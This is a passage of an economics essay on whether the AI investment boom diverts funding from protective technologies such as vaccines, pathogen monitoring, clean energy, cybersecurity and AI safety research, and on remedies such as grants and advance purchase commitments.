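A temporary boom could do permanent harm if it gave one technology a lead that others could never close. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, explain how this could happen with clean and polluting technologies. In their model, if scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field,

relative profit from clean research = price effect × market size effect × productivity effect

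The price effect draws research toward the less advanced technology, because its products are scarcer and sell for more. The market size effect draws research toward whichever technology has more workers using its machines. The productivity effect draws research toward the more advanced technology, because each invention builds on earlier inventions in the same field. When customers can easily substitute one technology's products for the other's, the market size and productivity effects outweigh the price effect, and research goes to the more advanced technology.

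Suppose polluting technology scores 100 on a productivity index and clean technology scores 50, and a year of research on either one raises its score by 10%. Without a subsidy, all scientists work on the polluting technology, and after ten years the scores are 259 and 50. A subsidy that moved every scientist to clean technology at the start would have closed the gap in about 8 years. After the ten-year delay, closing it would take about 18.

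Once clean technology has roughly caught up, scientists choose to work on it without a subsidy, so the policy can be temporary, although delaying it makes it last longer and cost more. If clean and polluting products are only weak substitutes, use of the polluting ones keeps growing even after research has shifted to clean technology, and the government has to intervene permanently.

The lock-in occurs only if the products are substitutes, one technology starts far enough ahead, and research mainly helps its own field. AI and most of the fields that compete with it for money don't meet the first condition, since a better chatbot doesn't replace a vaccine. When two technologies are complements, research in the model favors the one that lags behind. For example, if AI produces more candidate drugs than laboratories can test, improving the tests becomes more profitable. AI tools also help researchers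 in other fields, which weakens the third condition.

A head start is more worrying when technologies compete to do the same job. If data centers buy gas turbines instead of geothermal power, they enlarge the market for gas technology and make further research on it more profitable. A few years of AI enthusiasm could therefore permanently damage a particular energy technology, though it is unlikely to do the same to biotech as a whole.

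### Why the order of arrival matters

The theories so far treat a technology's value as independent of when other technologies arrive. *Differential Technology Development* gives a counterexample. There is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the massive epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of deliberately changing this order by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. A 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and others, which Sandberg draws on, defines the aim as using "risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." A technology can reduce another's risks in several ways:

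| Type | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Equipment that captures a power plant's carbon |
| Defensive technology | Protects people from the harm | A vaccine against an engineered virus |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Geothermal power instead of coal |

One argument for speeding up protection is that bans often fail. Sandberg reviews attempts to suppress technologies ranging from margarine to encryption and finds that none of the bans worked completely. Bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rules. An international ban on blinding laser weapons has held up fairly well, while bans on recreational drugs have not. Advanced AI needs large, visible data centers, but many companies and governments want it badly.

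Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for technologies that make defense easier than attack, such as secure software, vaccines and better indoor air. He argues that where defense is easy, people can be safe without giving a central authority sweeping power. He also thinks the pursuit of profit won't automatically produce these technologies, so people have to choose them deliberately.

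Relative timing matters more than speed. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a disaster is 2% in each year that a dangerous technology exists without a defense against it.

| | Danger arrives | Defense arrives | Years exposed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | Year 8 | Year 11 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Boom takes money from the defense | Year 8 | Year 12 | 4 | 7.8% |
| AI speeds up both equally | Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 | 5.9% |
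| AI speeds up the danger more | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 9.6% |
| AI speeds up the defense more | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 | 2.0% |

In the fourth row, the defense arrives a year earlier than it would have without AI, yet people face a greater risk. Faster progress in vaccines or cybersecurity therefore does not by itself show that the boom has made anyone safer.

### Vaccines and pathogen detection

Even before the AI boom, private investors had little reason to fund vaccines against possible pandemics, because nobody knew whether or when there would be customers. That is largely why governments and foundations created the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017. Venture capital helped build Moderna, but its investors were backing messenger RNA (mRNA) as a way to make many kinds of medicine.

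The clearest recent loss came from the US government, whose health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, in August 2025. That sum is about a fifth of what all American life sciences would have lost to AI in the first half of 2026 at a displacement rate of 0.01. The decision may also have discouraged private investors, who saw a major customer withdraw.

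Companies that detect pathogens also depend on public customers. In 2023 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention chose Verily, a company started by Google's parent Alphabet, for a five-year wastewater monitoring contract worth about $38 million, or $7.6 million a year. Even if investors valued a company at ten times its revenue, the contract would support a value of only $76 million, too little for a venture fund that relies on a few very large successes. Such a startup would struggle to raise venture capital with or without an AI boom.

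AI can speed up vaccine design, but people still have to make the vaccine and test it on volunteers. If design takes one year of a seven-year project, and AI cuts that year by 90%, the project finishes about 13% sooner. AI could save much more time if it also helped choose candidates that are less likely to fail in trials.

### Clean energy

Before the AI boom, clean energy received far more private money than pandemic vaccines did. During the boom, investors have favored technologies that supply or connect data centers, while carbon removal has lost funding.

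A clean technology such as geothermal may not reduce emissions when it powers a new data center, because existing coal plants can keep running as before. It helps the climate when the data center's purchase lowers the cost of later plants, which can then replace coal. Carbon removal has less to gain from data centers' demand for power, so if AI did take money from it, the boom made this part of the mix worse.

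AI tools can search for better battery materials or help operators run a grid, but construction is still slow, and power shortages around data centers may delay it further. The boom therefore probably speeds up the clean energy technologies that companies building data centers buy themselves, and has less effect on those that only governments or voluntary buyers want.

### Cybersecurity and AI safety

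Companies lose money when hackers break into their systems, so they pay for protection. Cybersecurity startups therefore have ordinary customers, and their investors can sell their stakes at a good price. In March 2025 Google agreed to buy the cloud security startup Wiz for $32 billion. AI gives attackers new tools and gives companies more software to protect, which should increase demand for security products. Crowding out is therefore less likely in cybersecurity than in vaccines.

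The neglected part of cybersecurity is free software that thousands of companies use but few pay to maintain. Public money has helped there. In 2025 DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in such software. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. At that price, volunteers could check far more code than they could by hand. But attackers can search the same public code, and defenders gain only if users install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws.

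AI safety research is harder to classify as crowded out by the boom, because it would barely exist without AI companies. Their safety teams grew as investors put money into the industry. Funding outside the companies was small. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million program in July. The two programs total about $60 million, or 0.03% of the $209 billion that American AI startups raised that year. This total leaves out other donors and the companies' own safety work.

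The rise in salaries caused by the boom may hurt independent safety groups more than a lack of donations, because they need the same machine-learning specialists as the companies whose models they examine.

AI can help with safety research too, for instance by running experiments or checking another model's behavior. How much this reduces risk depends on how much the same tools speed up the development of more capable models (see the timing table). If they speed it up as much as safety research or more, safety research can still fall behind.

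### Can AI make up for the lost money?

AI could help the fields it draws money away from by more than the lost funding would have. If the boom cuts a field's funding by 10%, researchers there can do as much as before once AI makes each dollar 11% more productive. If American startups outside AI would otherwise have raised money at their 2019 pace, they have lost 22% of their funding, and AI would need to make each dollar 28% more productive to offset the loss.

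Gains of that size are plausible in cybersecurity, where most of the work happens on computers, but harder to achieve in a clinical trial or a pilot plant. Even if gains offset the lost investment across the field as a whole, its youngest companies could fail for lack of a first investor. Still, the possibility of such gains is a good reason to doubt that displacement by itself leaves society with less protective technology.

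It is a weaker reply to concerns about timing, because AI also helps people who develop dangerous technologies. In his early account, Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it could help people deal with other dangers, but he also warned that it would bring dangers of its own. Whether someone sees the AI boom as protective or as the main threat depends on which effect they think is larger, and funding data can't settle that.

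Investors also have trouble telling protective technologies from dangerous ones. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and research on how a virus evades immunity could help people design either vaccines or weapons. Sandberg also points to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people rarely know much about a technology when they could influence it most. If donors paid extra for anything labeled "defensive", founders would have a reason to adopt the label, as many have done with "AI".

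Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, conclude that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing. This modest claim suggests concentrating on the easier cases. An air filter or a software patch has few harmful uses, while a general tool for designing viruses has many, even if its developer wants to make vaccines.

### Public research budgets

Much protective work depends on governments, so public budgets could offset investors' preference for AI, but in the United States they have done little of this. For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research, by about 40%, and the National Science Foundation by more than half. The proposal kept the foundation's spending on AI and quantum research at existing levels, so it would have reinforced investors' preference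 for AI.

Congress rejected the deepest cuts and kept both agencies' budgets fairly close to the previous year's. But an agency with a stable budget may still start fewer new projects. In 2025 the White House budget office told the NIH to pay for many multi-year grants in full upfront. With $10 million, an agency can start ten five-year projects that each cost $1 million a year, provided it receives more money later. If it has to pay for all five years upfront, it can start only two.

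The lapse in federal research grants for small businesses also came at a bad time for startups in unfashionable fields. Janeway and colleagues describe the program's first phase as one of the few public efforts to help young companies that has good evidence behind it. Companies that received the grants later filed more patents than similar companies without them and were much more likely to raise venture capital.

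AI wealth may pay for some of what governments don't. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, said it would commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. If it spends most of that money, the boom could add much more funding for protective work than it displaced. But the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so its ability to pay depends on the boom continuing or on selling the shares before the boom ends.

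### Choosing a remedy

A subsidy for AI startups in 2026 would repeat the mistake that Gompers and Lerner saw in earlier booms, when public programs followed venture capital into popular fields. It would add competitors to already crowded fields and, where engineers are scarce, mostly raise their pay. Gompers and Lerner recommend supporting technologies that investors are ignoring and helping venture-backed companies when the supply of venture capital is falling.

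How an agency chooses projects affects whether it follows that advice. Some agencies let managers with a specific technical need choose which small businesses get grants, and Gompers and Lerner credit this practice with funding many technologies that venture investors ignored. An Air Force research manager who wants a new composite material has good reason to fund it, even if materials are unfashionable with investors. A health agency could fund a sensor for airborne viruses in the same way.

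Public venture funds seem less promising. Janeway and colleagues cite research in which government-backed funds did worse than private funds when investing alone but equally well when investing alongside them. That is a problem for neglected fields, because a fund that waits for a private partner will invest in the sectors private investors already like. Tax credits for individuals who invest in startups increased investment but did not appear to produce more entrepreneurship, and many of the people who benefited were already investing.

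A buyer can make an advance purchase commitment instead of giving a subsidy. The buyer promises to pay for a product that meets certain standards, and owes nothing if no company delivers. In July 2020 the American government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorized it. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and other technology and consulting companies similarly set up Frontier with a commitment to buy $925 million of carbon removal.

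The buyer's promised payment has to be large to attract investors. If a vaccine costs $300 million to develop and has a 20% chance of success, a company needs to earn $1.5 billion from a success to break even on average. If the payment comes five years after the spending and investors require a 10% annual return, the company needs about $2.4 billion. Higher interest rates therefore make these commitments more expensive, whatever caused the rise. The buyer also has to describe the product in advance, which is possible for a vaccine against a known virus but much harder for AI safety research.

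Research grants suit that earlier stage because they pay for experiments before anyone knows what the product will be. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that subsidies and prizes have helped develop drugs for rare diseases, where returns to companies are low. They also warn that prizes can make crowding worse if researchers all pursue the same famous breakthrough. A donor worried about pandemics could avoid this by funding several approaches, such as vaccines, air filtration and wastewater monitoring, instead of offering one large prize for the first vaccine.

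Donors can use any of these remedies without knowing AI's displacement rate. A pandemic vaccine with large public benefits and few private customers deserves support whether its investors moved to AI or were never interested. The displacement rate matters more for deciding how much to spend and whether the support can end with the boom. If AI has temporarily drawn investors away from a promising energy company, two or three years of bridge funding may be enough, but wastewater monitoring will still need a public customer after the boom.
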